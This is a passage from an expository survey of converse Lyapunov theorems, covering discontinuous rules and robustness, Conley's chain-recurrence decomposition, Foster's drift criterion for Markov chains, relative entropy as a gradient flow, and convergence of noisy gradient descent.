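For the other direction, they start by placing the original inclusion inside a larger one that still converges and whose velocities vary at a locally bounded rate. Robustness is what makes room for it. With ω for the distance to the target and Sontag's α₁ for λ = 2, they then define

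V₁(x) = sup α₁(ω(φ(t, x)))e^t,

taking the supremum over all future times t and all solutions φ of the larger inclusion that start at x. Where Massera added up future distances, this formula takes the worst one, weighted by how late it occurs. Sontag's inequality makes V₁ finite, because each term is at most α₂(ω(x))e^(−t). Once the system has moved for a time s, every remaining term carries a weight smaller by a factor e^(−s), so V₁ has fallen by at least that factor.

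The supremum runs over solutions of the larger inclusion, where nearby states have nearby solutions. The slope of V₁ is therefore locally bounded, and one can smooth V₁ by local averaging, as Kurzweil did. If the supremum ran only over solutions of the original inclusion, V₁ might be discontinuous.

### A convergent rule with no continuous Lyapunov function

In discrete time, a rule f takes the state x to f(x) at each step, and a Lyapunov function has to satisfy V(f(x)) < V(x) away from the equilibrium. Consider the following rule on the real line:

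- f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 1.
- f(x) = 2 for every other x between 1/2 and 3/2.
- f(x) = 0 for all remaining x.

Every state reaches 0 in at most three steps, and states within 1/2 of 0 go there in one step, so 0 is asymptotically stable. However, no continuous V can fall at every step. States just beside 1 move to 2, so V(2) would be less than V at each of them, and by continuity V(2) ≤ V(1). But 2 moves to 1, so V(1) < V(2), a contradiction.

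The rule does have a discontinuous Lyapunov function, the sum of all distances from zero along the trajectory, including the starting one. This sum falls by |x| at each step. It is 1 at x = 1 but nearly 4 just beside it, and the convergence is fragile at this jump. If a disturbance, however small, makes the step from 2 land just beside 1, the next step goes back to 2. Repeating the disturbance keeps the system cycling between 2 and the neighbourhood of 1 forever. One can still call the sum an implicit objective of the exact rule, but a physical device or a computer with rounding errors need not decrease it when following the rule.

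In the general discrete-time result in Kellett's survey, a continuous Lyapunov function guarantees robustness for a set-valued rule with compact values. If the rule is also upper semicontinuous, robustness guarantees a smooth Lyapunov function. Kellett and Teel's *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations* (2002) proves that, for a single target point and an upper semicontinuous rule, global asymptotic stability is equivalent to the existence of a smooth Lyapunov function. One can test a discontinuous rule by adding the missing limits at each jump. In the example, 1 may then go to 0 or 2, which permits the endless cycle 1, 2, 1, 2, so stability is lost.

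Such rules also arise in engineering. In model predictive control, which is common in chemical plants, a controller plans a sequence of actions that minimizes a cost over a limited number of steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The resulting rule is often discontinuous, because a small change in the state can make a different plan optimal. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) presents controlled systems that are asymptotically stable but have no robustness. The examples involve either constraints on the state, or a short planning horizon combined with constraints on where a plan must end. In *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, Teel explains that arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the trajectories of such systems a fixed distance from the equilibrium. He also shows that some problems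 with state constraints can be reformulated to make stability robust.

Discontinuous controllers can still be robust, however. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, proves that a class of controllers is robust without assuming that the control rule or the optimal cost is continuous. When the optimal cost is discontinuous, the smooth Lyapunov function guaranteed by robustness must be a different function, so it is not the objective that the controller minimizes.

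### Which systems have a smooth Lyapunov function

The table lists when a smooth strict Lyapunov function exists. "Regular" means that F(x) is nonempty, compact and convex for every state x and that F is upper semicontinuous.

| Dynamics | Target | A smooth function exists exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = f(x), f continuous | compact set | the set is stable and attracts all solutions from nearby |
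| x′ ∈ F(x), F regular | compact set | the same |
| x′ ∈ F(x), F regular and varying at a locally bounded rate | any closed set | a KL bound holds |
| discrete steps, f continuous | compact set | the set is stable and attracts all nearby states |
| discrete steps, f discontinuous | compact set | convergence is robust |

For a compact target, the function is defined on the whole basin. For an unbounded closed set with a merely continuous f, a KL bound is enough if solutions cannot come in from infinity in finite time, or if slowing the system down by a factor that depends only on the distance to the set prevents this.

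Teel and Praly also allow one measure of distance for the starting state and another for later states. This covers systems in which only some quantities have to settle, such as a machine whose output converges while its internal variables keep moving. Here too, a smooth function exists exactly when convergence is robust, but whether a KL bound always implies robustness was still open in Kellett's 2015 survey. In *Converse Lyapunov theorems and robust asymptotic stability for hybrid systems*, Cai, Teel and Goebel extend the equivalence to systems that both flow and jump, with a bound that depends on the elapsed time and the number of jumps.

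## Conley's decomposition of every flow (1978–2025)

All the converse theorems so far assume a target to which the system converges. Charles Conley dropped that assumption. In his 1978 lecture notes *Isolated Invariant Sets and the Morse Index*, he proved that every flow on a compact space has a continuous function that decreases along every trajectory outside a certain set of recurrent states. The system may have several attractors, unstable equilibria, cycles or chaos, and the theorem doesn't require knowing any of them in advance.

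### Sorting five states downhill

The idea is easiest to see in a system with five states and arrows for the possible moves. State 1 leads to 2. State 2 leads back to 1 or on to 3. State 3 leads to 4 or 5, and each of those leads only to itself.

No function can fall along every arrow, because the loop between 1 and 2 would require V(1) > V(2) > V(1). If a move from a state to itself counts as a loop, states 4 and 5 also lie on loops, and only state 3 does not. At best, a function can be constant on each loop and fall along the other arrows.

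We can build one from the sets of states that no arrow leaves. Apart from the empty set and the whole system, these are {4}, {5}, {4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. For each set, we define a function that is 0 on the set and 1 elsewhere. It never rises along an arrow, because arrows can enter the set but not leave it. We then add the four functions with weights 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and 2/81.

| State | {4} | {5} | {4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} | Weighted sum |
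|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80/81 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 78/81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54/81 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18/81 |

The sum falls from state 2 to state 3 and from state 3 to either state 4 or state 5, and it is constant on the loops. State 5 has a higher sum than state 4 only because {4} is listed first. Listing {5} first would reverse their order, and nothing in the system favors either order. Conley's proof uses the same construction for flows, with infinitely many sets if necessary.

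### Loops with small jumps

Conley's definition of a loop in a flow allows small errors along the way, because requiring an exact return is too strict. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) quotes his reasoning that equations for processes such as the fluctuation of animal populations are only roughly right, so one should study them in rough terms.

An (ε, T)-chain from x to y follows the flow for a time of at least T, jumps a distance less than ε, follows the flow again, and so on until a jump lands on y. Formally, it consists of states x = x₀, x₁, …, x_k = y and times t₀, …, t_(k−1), all at least T, such that

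d(φ(t_j, x_j), x_(j+1)) < ε for every j,

where d is the distance between two states. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0 and every T > 0, there is an (ε, T)-chain from it back to itself. Two chain-recurrent states belong to the same component if such chains lead from each to the other.

Without the minimum time T, one could make many tiny jumps with no time between them and cross the space regardless of the flow. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) proves that any fixed T gives the same chain-recurrent set and the same components. They also stay the same if one observes the system only once per unit of time and allows a jump at each observation.

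Equilibria and periodic orbits are chain recurrent, but so are many states that do not look recurrent at first. Consider a frictionless pendulum, restricted to states up to some energy limit. Energy is constant along each trajectory, but small jumps can change it slightly, and enough of them can take the pendulum between any two energies within the limit. All these states therefore form a single component.

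This is a case of a general result in Franks's *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017). If an invertible continuous map of a connected compact space preserves a finite measure, such as area, that is positive on every open region, then chains join every state to every other. The successive images of a small region all have the same measure, so they cannot all be disjoint, or their total would be infinite. Some trajectory must therefore return to the region, and small jumps at either end turn it into a loop. The states that share loops with a given state form an open set, and a connected space cannot split into several disjoint open sets, so all states belong to the same one.

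With any friction, the pendulum has only two chain-recurrent states, hanging and upright, each in its own component. A chain that starts at any other state can no longer return to it if the jumps are small enough, because the flow loses more energy between jumps than the jumps can restore.

### The theorem and its proof

Conley's theorem states that every flow on a compact metric space (a compact set with a distance between its points) has a continuous function V with three properties:

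- V falls strictly along trajectories outside the chain-recurrent set.
- V is constant on each component of that set, and different components have different values.
- The values of V on the chain-recurrent set are nowhere dense, so every interval of numbers contains a smaller interval free of them.

Such a V is a complete Lyapunov function. One example is the energy of the pendulum with friction, restricted to states with energy up to any chosen limit of at least 2. The energy falls over any positive length of time unless the pendulum is at an equilibrium, and it equals 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. The definition allows the momentary pauses at the end of each swing because it compares values at different times and does not require a negative orbital derivative at every state.

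For flows, trapping regions replace the sets that no arrow leaves. A trapping region is an open set U such that, from some time onwards, the flow carries the closure of U into U. The attractor A of U is the set of states that remain after following U forward forever. Its repeller A* is the set of all states outside A's basin, and it is an attractor when time is reversed. Every state in neither set approaches A forward in time and A* backward in time.

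The word "attractor" has a broad meaning here. Two stable equilibria together form an attractor, and so does the whole space, with the empty set as its repeller. Lewis calls these sets "attracting sets" and reserves "attractor" for sets that cannot be divided further.

The proof adds up one function per attractor, so it first shows that there are only countably many attractors. A compact metric space has a countable list of open sets whose unions give every other open set. Since an attractor is compact, finitely many sets from the list cover it without leaving its trapping region. Following those sets forward in time leads back to the attractor, so the finite selection identifies it, and a countable list has only countably many finite selections.

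The attractors also determine the chain-recurrent set. A state is chain recurrent exactly when, for every attractor Aₙ, it lies in Aₙ or in Aₙ*. If a state x lies in neither for some Aₙ, its trajectory moves through smaller and smaller trapping regions around Aₙ. A gap separates the edge of one region from the next, and a chain with jumps shorter than the gap cannot get back to x.

Conversely, suppose that x is not chain recurrent. Then for some ε and T, no (ε, T)-chain leads from x back to itself. Let U be the set of states that (ε, T)-chains starting at x can reach. U is a trapping region, because if the flow carries a state in U for a time T, every state less than ε from where it arrives is also in U. The trajectory of x enters U but x is not in U, so x lies in the basin of the attractor inside U but outside that attractor. A similar argument shows that two chain-recurrent states are in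 different components exactly when some attractor contains one of them and its repeller contains the other.

The next step is to find, for each n, a function Vₙ that is 0 on Aₙ, 1 on Aₙ*, and strictly falling elsewhere. If both sets are nonempty, one can start with relative distance,

g(x) = d(x, Aₙ) / (d(x, Aₙ) + d(x, Aₙ*)).

This has the right values on the two sets but may rise along the way between them. Taking its largest future value,

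h(x) = sup g(φ(t, x)) over all t ≥ 0,

gives a function that never rises but may stay level for a while. A weighted average over the future removes the level stretches:

Vₙ(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) h(φ(t, x)) dt.

If Vₙ were the same at x and at φ(s, x), then h would repeat every s units of time. Since h never rises, it would be constant, but it starts positive and tends to zero as the trajectory approaches Aₙ. *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Razvan, 2000) uses this combination of a supremum and an integral for flows. The supremum also appears in Teel and Praly's construction, and the integral in Massera's. Like Zubov's W, Vₙ is 0 on the attractor and tends to 1 at the edge of the basin, but Vₙ is also defined beyond the edge.

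Finally, set

V(x) = Σ 2 · 3^(−n) Vₙ(x), summing over all n.

Outside the chain-recurrent set, at least one Vₙ falls strictly and none rises, so V falls. On the chain-recurrent set, every Vₙ is 0 or 1, so the base-3 expansion of V has only the digits 0 and 2, and the nth digit shows whether the state is in Aₙ or Aₙ*. Two states with the same digits are on the same side of every attractor, so they belong to the same component. The values of V on the chain-recurrent set therefore lie in the Cantor set, which consists of the numbers that can be written in base 3 without the digit 1 and is nowhere dense.

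The factor 3^(−n) ensures that different components get different values. Razvan uses 2^(−n), which is enough to make the sum decrease along orbits outside the chain-recurrent set. But in base 2, 0.1000… and 0.0111… are the same number, so two components could get the same value.

### One system that descends and one that cannot

The flow of x′ = x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 has equilibria at both ends, and every state between them moves towards 1. The state 1/2 is not chain recurrent. After flowing from 1/2 for at least one unit of time, the state is at least 0.73, and a jump of less than 0.1 leaves it above 0.63. Every later stretch of flow, also at least one unit long, again takes it to at least 0.73, so it never gets back to 1/2. A similar argument, with smaller jumps where needed, excludes every other state between the ends. The chain-recurrent set is therefore just the two ends,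 each in its own component.

The only attractor other than the empty set and the whole interval is {1}, with repeller {0}. The relative distance is g(x) = 1 − x. It already falls along trajectories, so h = g. With the solution of the equation in the integral, one gets

V₁(x) = 1 + x ln x / (1 − x),

which falls from 1 near x = 0, through about 0.31 at x = 1/2, to 0 near x = 1. The simpler function 1 − x also qualifies as a complete Lyapunov function. In either case, V is highest at x = 0, and a system that starts there stays there forever. A complete Lyapunov function falls wherever the system makes progress, but this does not mean that the system always reaches its minimum.

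In the earlier example of a point moving round the circle according to θ′ = 1 − cos θ, the equilibrium at θ = 0 attracts every trajectory but is unstable. A chain from 0 back to 0 can jump slightly forward, follow the flow almost all the way round, and jump the last bit. With jumps of 0.01, the trip takes about 400 units of time, and smaller jumps make it longer. Every state lies on such a chain, so the whole circle is a single chain-recurrent component and every complete Lyapunov function is constant.

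Every continuous function V that never rises along trajectories is constant here. Each trajectory other than the equilibrium approaches θ = 0 in both backward and forward time, so V approaches V(0) in both directions. Since V never rises, it must equal V(0) along the whole trajectory.

A discontinuous function can still decrease along every trajectory that is not already at 0. One example is the distance left to travel, V(θ) = 2π − θ for 0 < θ < 2π, with V(0) = 0. But even a tiny push forward from the equilibrium raises V from 0 to almost 2π. As with the discontinuous rule in the previous section, one can call V an implicit objective only as long as nothing disturbs the system.

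The instability on the circle is unavoidable because, on a compact space with more than one state, no equilibrium of a flow can be stable and also attract every state. If one did, the flow would eventually carry the whole space into a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. This is impossible because a flow is reversible, so the image of the whole space is always the whole space.

Norton compares two discrete-time maps of the circle. Both have fixed points at the top and bottom, and under both maps every state converges to a fixed point. With f(θ) = θ + α cos θ and a small positive α, states on both sides move up, so only the two fixed points are chain recurrent and a complete Lyapunov function falls from bottom to top. With f(θ) = θ + α cos² θ, states move up on the right and down on the left. A small jump past each fixed point completes the circuit, so every state is chain recurrent. Only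 the first map has a nonconstant complete Lyapunov function, so the convergence of every trajectory to a fixed point does not guarantee that one exists.

### What happens inside a component

Norton proposed calling Conley's result the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems, by analogy with the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. Conley's theorem divides the states of any system into a chain-recurrent part and a "gradient-like" part, where a continuous function decreases as the system moves. This function is Norton's answer to the anticipated objection that the theorem is a truism because states obviously either recur or do not.

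That answer seems right for the gradient-like part, but some systems have none. A complete Lyapunov function is constant on each component, so it can't be used to distinguish an equilibrium from a cycle or from chaos there. On a connected space, the function is constant everywhere both for a system that mixes everything thoroughly and for one that never moves, because even when nothing moves, small jumps alone can carry a chain from any state to any other. Lewis similarly notes that the theorem separates transient from recurrent behaviour, but that the recurrent part can be extremely complicated.

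A "gradient-like" flow need not follow steepest descent, and its complete Lyapunov function is not unique. Norton notes that these functions can put the components in many orders, as long as they respect the order in which chains connect them. In the five-state example, states 1 and 2 must be above both 4 and 5, but 4 and 5 can go in either order. The theorem doesn't specify how fast the function falls, but later results make it possible to prescribe this rate.

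Conley's theorem gives every flow on a compact space a function that one could call an implicit objective. But for a wholly recurrent system this function is constant, so any behaviour minimizes it. For other systems, it constrains behaviour only where small errors cannot return the system to an earlier state.

### Larger spaces, smoother functions and corrected proofs

Conley proved his theorem for continuous-time flows on compact spaces. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Franks extended it to invertible maps, and Mike Hurley extended it to non-invertible continuous maps and to noncompact spaces.

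Without compactness, if the bound ε on the jumps is fixed, which states are chain recurrent can depend on the choice of distance. Lewis illustrates this with the upper half-plane, where every point moves steadily to the right. With ordinary distance, no state is chain recurrent. Hyperbolic distance, which divides small ordinary distances at height y by y, has the same convergent sequences but makes every state chain recurrent. A chain can climb until a long step to the left has hyperbolic length less than ε, go back further than the flow has carried it, and come down again.

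Hurley's solution was to replace the constant ε with a positive continuous function ε(x), which can shrink as fast as necessary far away. Chain recurrence then no longer depends on the choice of distance. In 1998, he proved that every continuous map of a separable metric space has a complete Lyapunov function. (A space is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point.)

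In 2011, Mauro Patrão extended this result to continuous time, including semiflows. In a semiflow, every state has a definite future, but trajectories can merge, so a state may have several possible pasts. Lewis found two errors in Patrão's proof. It assumes that every component is connected, but Lewis knows of a proof only for compact spaces. It also assumes that if no trajectory leaves a set, none enters it. This is true for invariant sets of flows but false for semiflows. The draining tank from the previous section is a counterexample, since an empty tank stays empty but a full one empties in finite time. Lewis also corrected mistakes in a 1995 paper by Hurley, and new ones that Choi, Chu and Park made in 2002 while correcting it.

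Lewis keeps Patrão's main idea. Start with a complete Lyapunov function ℓ for the map that moves the system forward by one unit of time, and average it over that unit:

L(x) = ∫₀¹ ℓ(φ(s, x)) ds.

As time passes, the average loses the values of ℓ at the start of the interval and gains values from one time unit later, which are no higher. L therefore never increases, and it strictly decreases outside the chain-recurrent set. A trajectory that starts in a component stays there, where ℓ is constant, so L equals ℓ on the chain-recurrent set and still takes different values on different components.

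This already proves the theorem, but Lewis then wrongly argues that L never takes the same value at a recurrent and a nonrecurrent state. A counterexample is x′ = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, where trajectories leave 0 for one end or the other. L has different values at the two ends, so on the way from 0 to the end with the lower value, some nonrecurrent state must have the same value of L as the other end. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which only compares recurrent states with one another.

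For differential equations, a smooth V is also desirable because it has an orbital derivative. In *Smooth Complete Lyapunov Functions for ODEs* (2021), Hafstein and Suhr proved that a smooth complete Lyapunov function exists for every continuous right-hand side on a connected open set of n-dimensional space, even if some states have several possible futures. Its orbital derivative is zero on the chain-recurrent set and negative everywhere else. Numerical methods for computing the decomposition also rely on this property.

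Hafstein and Suhr's proof uses an idea from general relativity, where a time function increases along every path that a particle or light ray can take. Such a function exists if no small change to the geometry of spacetime would let a path return to its own past. Hafstein and Suhr start with paths that can only follow the flow's direction at each state, then also allow slightly different directions. They prove that a state is chain recurrent exactly when, however narrow the range of extra directions, some allowed path leads from the state back to itself. Allowing small, continuous errors in direction therefore gives the same recurrent states as allowing a chain's occasional jumps. The next section covers what still holds when the errors are random, as in noisy algorithms.

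They also show by example that a function can never rise along trajectories and still not be a complete Lyapunov function. In the rotation x′ = −y, y′ = x, every trajectory is a circle around the origin, so the squared distance from the origin stays constant along each one. But small jumps connect the circles, which makes the whole plane one component. Only constant functions are complete Lyapunov functions for this system.

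### Ranking game-playing agents

Recurrent components are also useful for ranking agents when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) drew a directed graph with a vertex for each combination of strategies and an arrow wherever one player does at least as well by switching. Play eventually enters a component of the graph that no arrow leaves, which they called a Markov–Conley chain. They then added a small probability of other switches and ranked strategies by how often the resulting random process uses them in the long run. They applied the method to agents for Go, chess, simulated football and poker. Conley's theorem only motivates the choice of components. A complete Lyapunov function is constant on each one, so the ranking within a component comes from the random process. In *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response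 Graph*, Biggar and Shames (2023) made the connection to flows more precise for the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies that do better than average become more common. They showed that every chain component from which no chain leads to another component contains a component of the graph that no arrow leaves.

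## Markov chains and noisy algorithms (1953–2026)

The errors in Conley's chains are arbitrary but small, whereas in many systems the errors are random and never stop. If noise can push a system away from its resting state, no function with a strict minimum there can fall at every step. Such a function may still fall on average, and much of the theory still holds under that weaker requirement.

A Markov chain is a random process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. If PV(x) is the expected value of V one step after the state x, the difference PV(x) − V(x) is called the drift. It plays the role of the orbital derivative and, like that derivative, can be computed without following any trajectory.

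### Foster's criterion and its converse

Foster (1953), in *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes*, wanted general tests for whether a queue is stable. A Markov chain with countably many states, each reachable from every other, is positive recurrent if the expected time to return to each state is finite. It then has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the states that a further step leaves unchanged.

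In its modern form, Foster's criterion is that the chain is positive recurrent exactly when there are a function V ≥ 0 and a finite set F of states such that

PV(x) ≤ V(x) − 1 for x outside F, and PV(x) is finite for x in F.

For example, suppose a queue grows by one person with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise shrinks by one, or stays empty if no one is waiting. With V(x) = 5x and F = {0}, the expected next value of V from a queue of length x > 0 is 5x + 5(0.4 − 0.6) = 5x − 1. The criterion holds, even though V rises at 40% of the steps.

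To see why the criterion is sufficient, let τ be the time at which the chain first reaches F. Until then, the sum of V and the number of steps taken is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is no higher than its current value. The expected sum therefore never exceeds its starting value V(x), and since V is not negative, the expected value of τ is at most V(x). Each return to F takes a finite time on average, and because F has finitely many states, the chain is positive recurrent.

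For the converse, suppose that the chain is positive recurrent. Choose any nonempty finite set F and let V(x) be the expected time to reach F from x, with V = 0 on F. This time is finite. If it were infinite from some x, then some state in F from which the chain can reach x before coming back to F would have an infinite expected return time. From a state x outside F, the first step takes one unit of time and the rest takes PV(x) on average, so

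V(x) = 1 + PV(x).

V therefore falls by exactly 1 on average. For x in F, PV(x) is one less than the expected time to return to F, which is finite.

This is Massera's construction again, adding 1 for every step outside F and 0 for every step inside. It is the smallest function that works, because the first half of the proof shows that any V satisfying the criterion is at least the expected time to reach F. In the queue example, the expected time to empty from length x is exactly 5x.

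Finite sets are of little use when the state is a real number, because the chain may never hit a given one. Meyn and Tweedie (1992), in *Stability of Markovian Processes I*, replace them with "petite" sets. A set is petite if, for some random choice of observation time, the probability of finding the chain in any given region has a lower bound that is the same for all starting states in the set, and these bounds are not all zero. If the observation time can be a fixed number of steps, the set is small. *T. E. Harris's contributions to recurrent Markov processes and stochastic flows* (2011) gives Tweedie's version of the criterion for small sets. If V falls by at least c on average outside the set, and its expected next value is at most k inside it, then the expected return time to the set is at most 1 + k/c.

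A weaker kind of recurrence needs a weaker drift condition. If the queue grows and shrinks with equal probability, it is certain to become empty again, but the expected wait is infinite. The function V(x) = x then neither rises nor falls on average outside {0}. *A note on Foster-Lyapunov drift condition for recurrence of Markov chains* proves that a drift condition is necessary as well as sufficient for recurrence on general state spaces, answering a question Meyn and Tweedie raised in their 1993 monograph.

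### Gradient descent with noise

Gradient descent minimizes a function by repeatedly taking a small step against its gradient. Apply it to x²/2, whose gradient is x, with step size 0.1, and suppose that each measurement of the gradient has an independent error ξ with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

x_(k+1) = x_k − 0.1(x_k + ξ_k) = 0.9x_k − 0.1ξ_k.

Squaring this and averaging over the error gives the expected next value of V(x) = x²:

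PV(x) = 0.81x² + 0.01, so PV(x) − V(x) = −0.19x² + 0.01.

Without noise, V would fall at every state except zero, but with noise it falls on average only where x² is above 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.053, or more than about 0.23 from the minimum. Closer in, the noise raises V by more than the gradient step lowers it. Outside the interval from −0.325 to 0.325, V falls by at least 0.01 on average, so 100x² satisfies the "at least 1 lower" condition there. The expected time to reach the interval from x = 1 is therefore at most 100 steps. This bound is loose, since reaching the interval without noise takes 11 steps.

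If the variance of x_k is s at one step, it is 0.81s + 0.01 at the next, so it stays constant only at s = 0.1/1.9. For a general step size η between 0 and 2, the variance converges to η/(2 − η), so halving a small step size roughly halves the limiting variance.

The probability distribution of x_k converges, but x_k itself never converges to a point. Long after the start, the algorithm still moves by about 0.1 in a typical step. Two runs that start at different places but receive the same errors get 10% closer at every step, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. If the errors have a normal distribution, the limit is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.23. Meyn and Tweedie remark that convergence of Markov chains is most likely to be convergence in distribution, whereas stability in dynamical systems commonly means that trajectories approach a fixed point.

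In this example, the minimum of x²/2 is still the algorithm's most likely location. That is not true in general. In neural networks, noise can make training favour a different function from the one it was set to minimize, as a later section explains.

### Relative entropy falls for every ergodic chain

The state of a Markov chain moves randomly, but its distribution changes deterministically. If μ lists the current probabilities of the states and P is the matrix of transition probabilities, the next distribution is μP. One can therefore look for an ordinary Lyapunov function on the space of distributions.

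Take a finite ergodic chain, which can get from any state to any other and is not tied to a fixed period. Its distribution converges to the stationary distribution π from every start. The relative entropy of μ with respect to π is

D(μ‖π) = Σ μ_i ln(μ_i/π_i),

which is zero when μ = π and positive otherwise. To show that it never rises, let r_i = μ_i/π_i be the factor by which state i is over-represented. After one step, the factor for state j is

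r′_j = Σ_i (π_i P_ij/π_j) r_i.

The weights in brackets add up to 1 over i, because π is stationary. Each new factor is therefore an average of old ones. For a convex function f, the value of f at an average is at most the average of its values, so

Σ_j π_j f(r′_j) ≤ Σ_j Σ_i π_i P_ij f(r_i) = Σ_i π_i f(r_i).

Every convex function f gives an f-divergence that never rises. The choice f(r) = r ln r gives relative entropy, f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared distance, and f(r) = |r − 1| gives twice the total variation distance.

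Relative entropy may stay level for a step, as the pendulum's energy does at the end of a swing. But an ergodic chain can get from every state to every other in any large enough number of steps, so all the weights over that many steps are positive. Averaging then strictly lowers relative entropy unless all the factors were already equal, which means that μ = π. If the chain jumps at random moments in continuous time, all the weights are positive after any length of time, so relative entropy falls strictly from the start.

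The argument uses almost nothing about the chain except its stationary distribution π, and the formula for D depends on the chain only through π. Two chains that converge to the same π therefore share this Lyapunov function, even if they converge in very different ways.

### When the distribution follows steepest descent

A gradient system must move in the direction of steepest descent of a function, for some way of measuring distance, which is a stronger condition than lowering the function. Three continuous-time chains with the states 1, 2 and 3 show how this stronger condition can fail. All three have a uniform stationary distribution, so relative entropy is the same function for each. The eigenvalues are those of the generator Q, the matrix of jump rates, excluding the eigenvalue 0 that every generator has.

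| Jumps | Reversible | Eigenvalues | Steepest descent of |
|---|---|---|---|
| every state to every other at rate 1 | yes | −3, −3 | relative entropy |
| 1→2 at rate 2; 2→1, 2→3 and 3→1 at rate 1 | no | −2, −3 | another function, not relative entropy |
| 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1 at rate 1 | no | −3/2 ± (√3/2)i | no function |

A chain is reversible if π_i Q_ij = π_j Q_ji for every pair of states, so that in the long run it jumps from i to j as often as from j to i. Maas's *Gradient flows of the entropy for finite Markov chains* (2011) proved that the distribution of every reversible finite chain follows the steepest descent of relative entropy. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto had shown this in 1998 for the spread of heat in ordinary space, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. That distance doesn't work for a finite chain,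 because it grows like the square root of the probability moved between two states, so even a smooth change has infinite speed.

Maas's replacement makes the penalty for moving probability between two states depend on how much is already there. If ρ is the probability of each state divided by its stationary probability, the net flow from x to y in a reversible chain is proportional to ρ(x) − ρ(y). The slope of relative entropy between them is ln ρ(x) − ln ρ(y). Maas divides the penalty by the logarithmic mean of ρ(x) and ρ(y), which is the first difference divided by the second. Steepest descent of relative entropy then gives exactly the chain's own flow. Relative entropy falls at a rate that *The gradient flow approach to hydrodynamic limits for the simple exclusion process* (2015) calls the entropy production. This rate is the sum of the products of these two differences, weighted by the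 jump rates, and no product is negative.

*On the relation between gradient flows and the large-deviation principle* (2013) offers a reason why entropy in particular appears. For many independent copies of a reversible chain, the formula for the improbability of each collective path already contains a gradient structure driven by half the relative entropy, although the speed in this structure need not be proportional to the slope.

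Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, proved the converse of Maas's theorem. If a chain follows the steepest descent of relative entropy, it is reversible. If other functions are allowed, the chain follows the steepest descent of some function exactly when Q is real-diagonalizable, meaning it has a full set of real eigenvectors.

The proof looks at distributions close to π. At π + h, the distribution changes at the rate hQ. If g(u, v) is the inner product that measures distance at π, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the function there, then steepest descent requires, to first order,

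g(hQ, v) = −M(h, v) for every h and v whose entries add up to zero.

Second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so M is symmetric. In coordinates perpendicular for g, Q must be symmetric too, and its eigenvalues are real. For relative entropy, M(h, v) = Σ h_i v_i/π_i, and the same condition becomes reversibility. In the third chain, the distribution spirals into the uniform one. If the chain starts in state 1, the probability of being there drops below 1/3 after 1.8 units of time and later rises again. Relative entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.05 in the first unit of time. Near π, however, no smooth function and metric can make a spiral follow steepest descent.

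In the other direction, Dietert declares the eigenvectors perpendicular and of length 1, and takes half the sum of the squared coordinates along them, each multiplied by the size of its eigenvalue. For the second chain, this gives

F(p) = (p₁ − p₃)² + (3/2)(p₁ − 1/3)².

This function is not obvious from the jump rates, and deriving both it and the metric involves solving the system first. *Gradient flows for bounded linear evolution equations* (2021) extends the construction to infinitely many dimensions.

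Even for a reversible chain, the description is not unique. Dietert shows that with three or more states, one can change the metric at any distribution other than π without changing the flow. For two states, Maas had proved, under mild conditions, that only one metric works for relative entropy. If the same function must work for every reversible chain with the same π, it must agree with a positive multiple of relative entropy up to second order at π, apart from an added constant. It can differ further away, and the quadratic function with those second derivatives also works.

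### Steps that shrink

To converge to a point despite the noise, an algorithm can take smaller and smaller steps. The standard tool for proving convergence is a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. *Stochastic Krasnoselskii-Mann Iterations* (2026) states it for random quantities Y_k, X_k and Z_k that are never negative. Suppose that, given everything known at step k,

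E[Y_(k+1)] ≤ (1 + η_k)Y_k − X_k + Z_k,

where the η_k are fixed nonnegative numbers with a finite sum and the Z_k almost surely have a finite sum. Then, almost surely, Y_k converges and the X_k have a finite sum.

Y is the Lyapunov function, X is its guaranteed fall, and η and Z measure how much noise can raise it. The theorem allows Y to rise on average, provided the η's and Z's have finite sums. If every η_k is zero, adding the past X's to Y and subtracting the past Z's gives a supermartingale. By Doob's theorem, a supermartingale with a fixed lower bound converges. The sum of the Z's is finite but may have no fixed bound, so the proof in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) stops the process if the sum exceeds a limit, then raises that limit.

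For the noisy quadratic with step γ_k, the expected next value of x² is

(1 − γ_k)²x² + γ_k² = (1 + γ_k²)x² − 2γ_k x² + γ_k².

The theorem applies if the squares of the steps have a finite sum. Then x² converges, and the sum of γ_k x_k² is finite. If the steps also have an infinite sum, x² must converge to zero. The constant step 0.1 allows an increase of 0.01 at every iteration, and these increases have an infinite sum, so the theorem does not apply.

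With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, x_k equals minus the average of the first k errors, and its variance is 1/k. The limiting variance for the constant step is 1/19, so the shrinking steps give the same variance at k = 19 and a lower one after that.

*An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) points out that the Robbins-Siegmund theorem cannot give a rate of convergence in full generality, because it includes Doob's theorem as a special case, where convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with learning algorithms that the theorem does not cover, because their noise term has an infinite sum, although the sum of its squares is finite.

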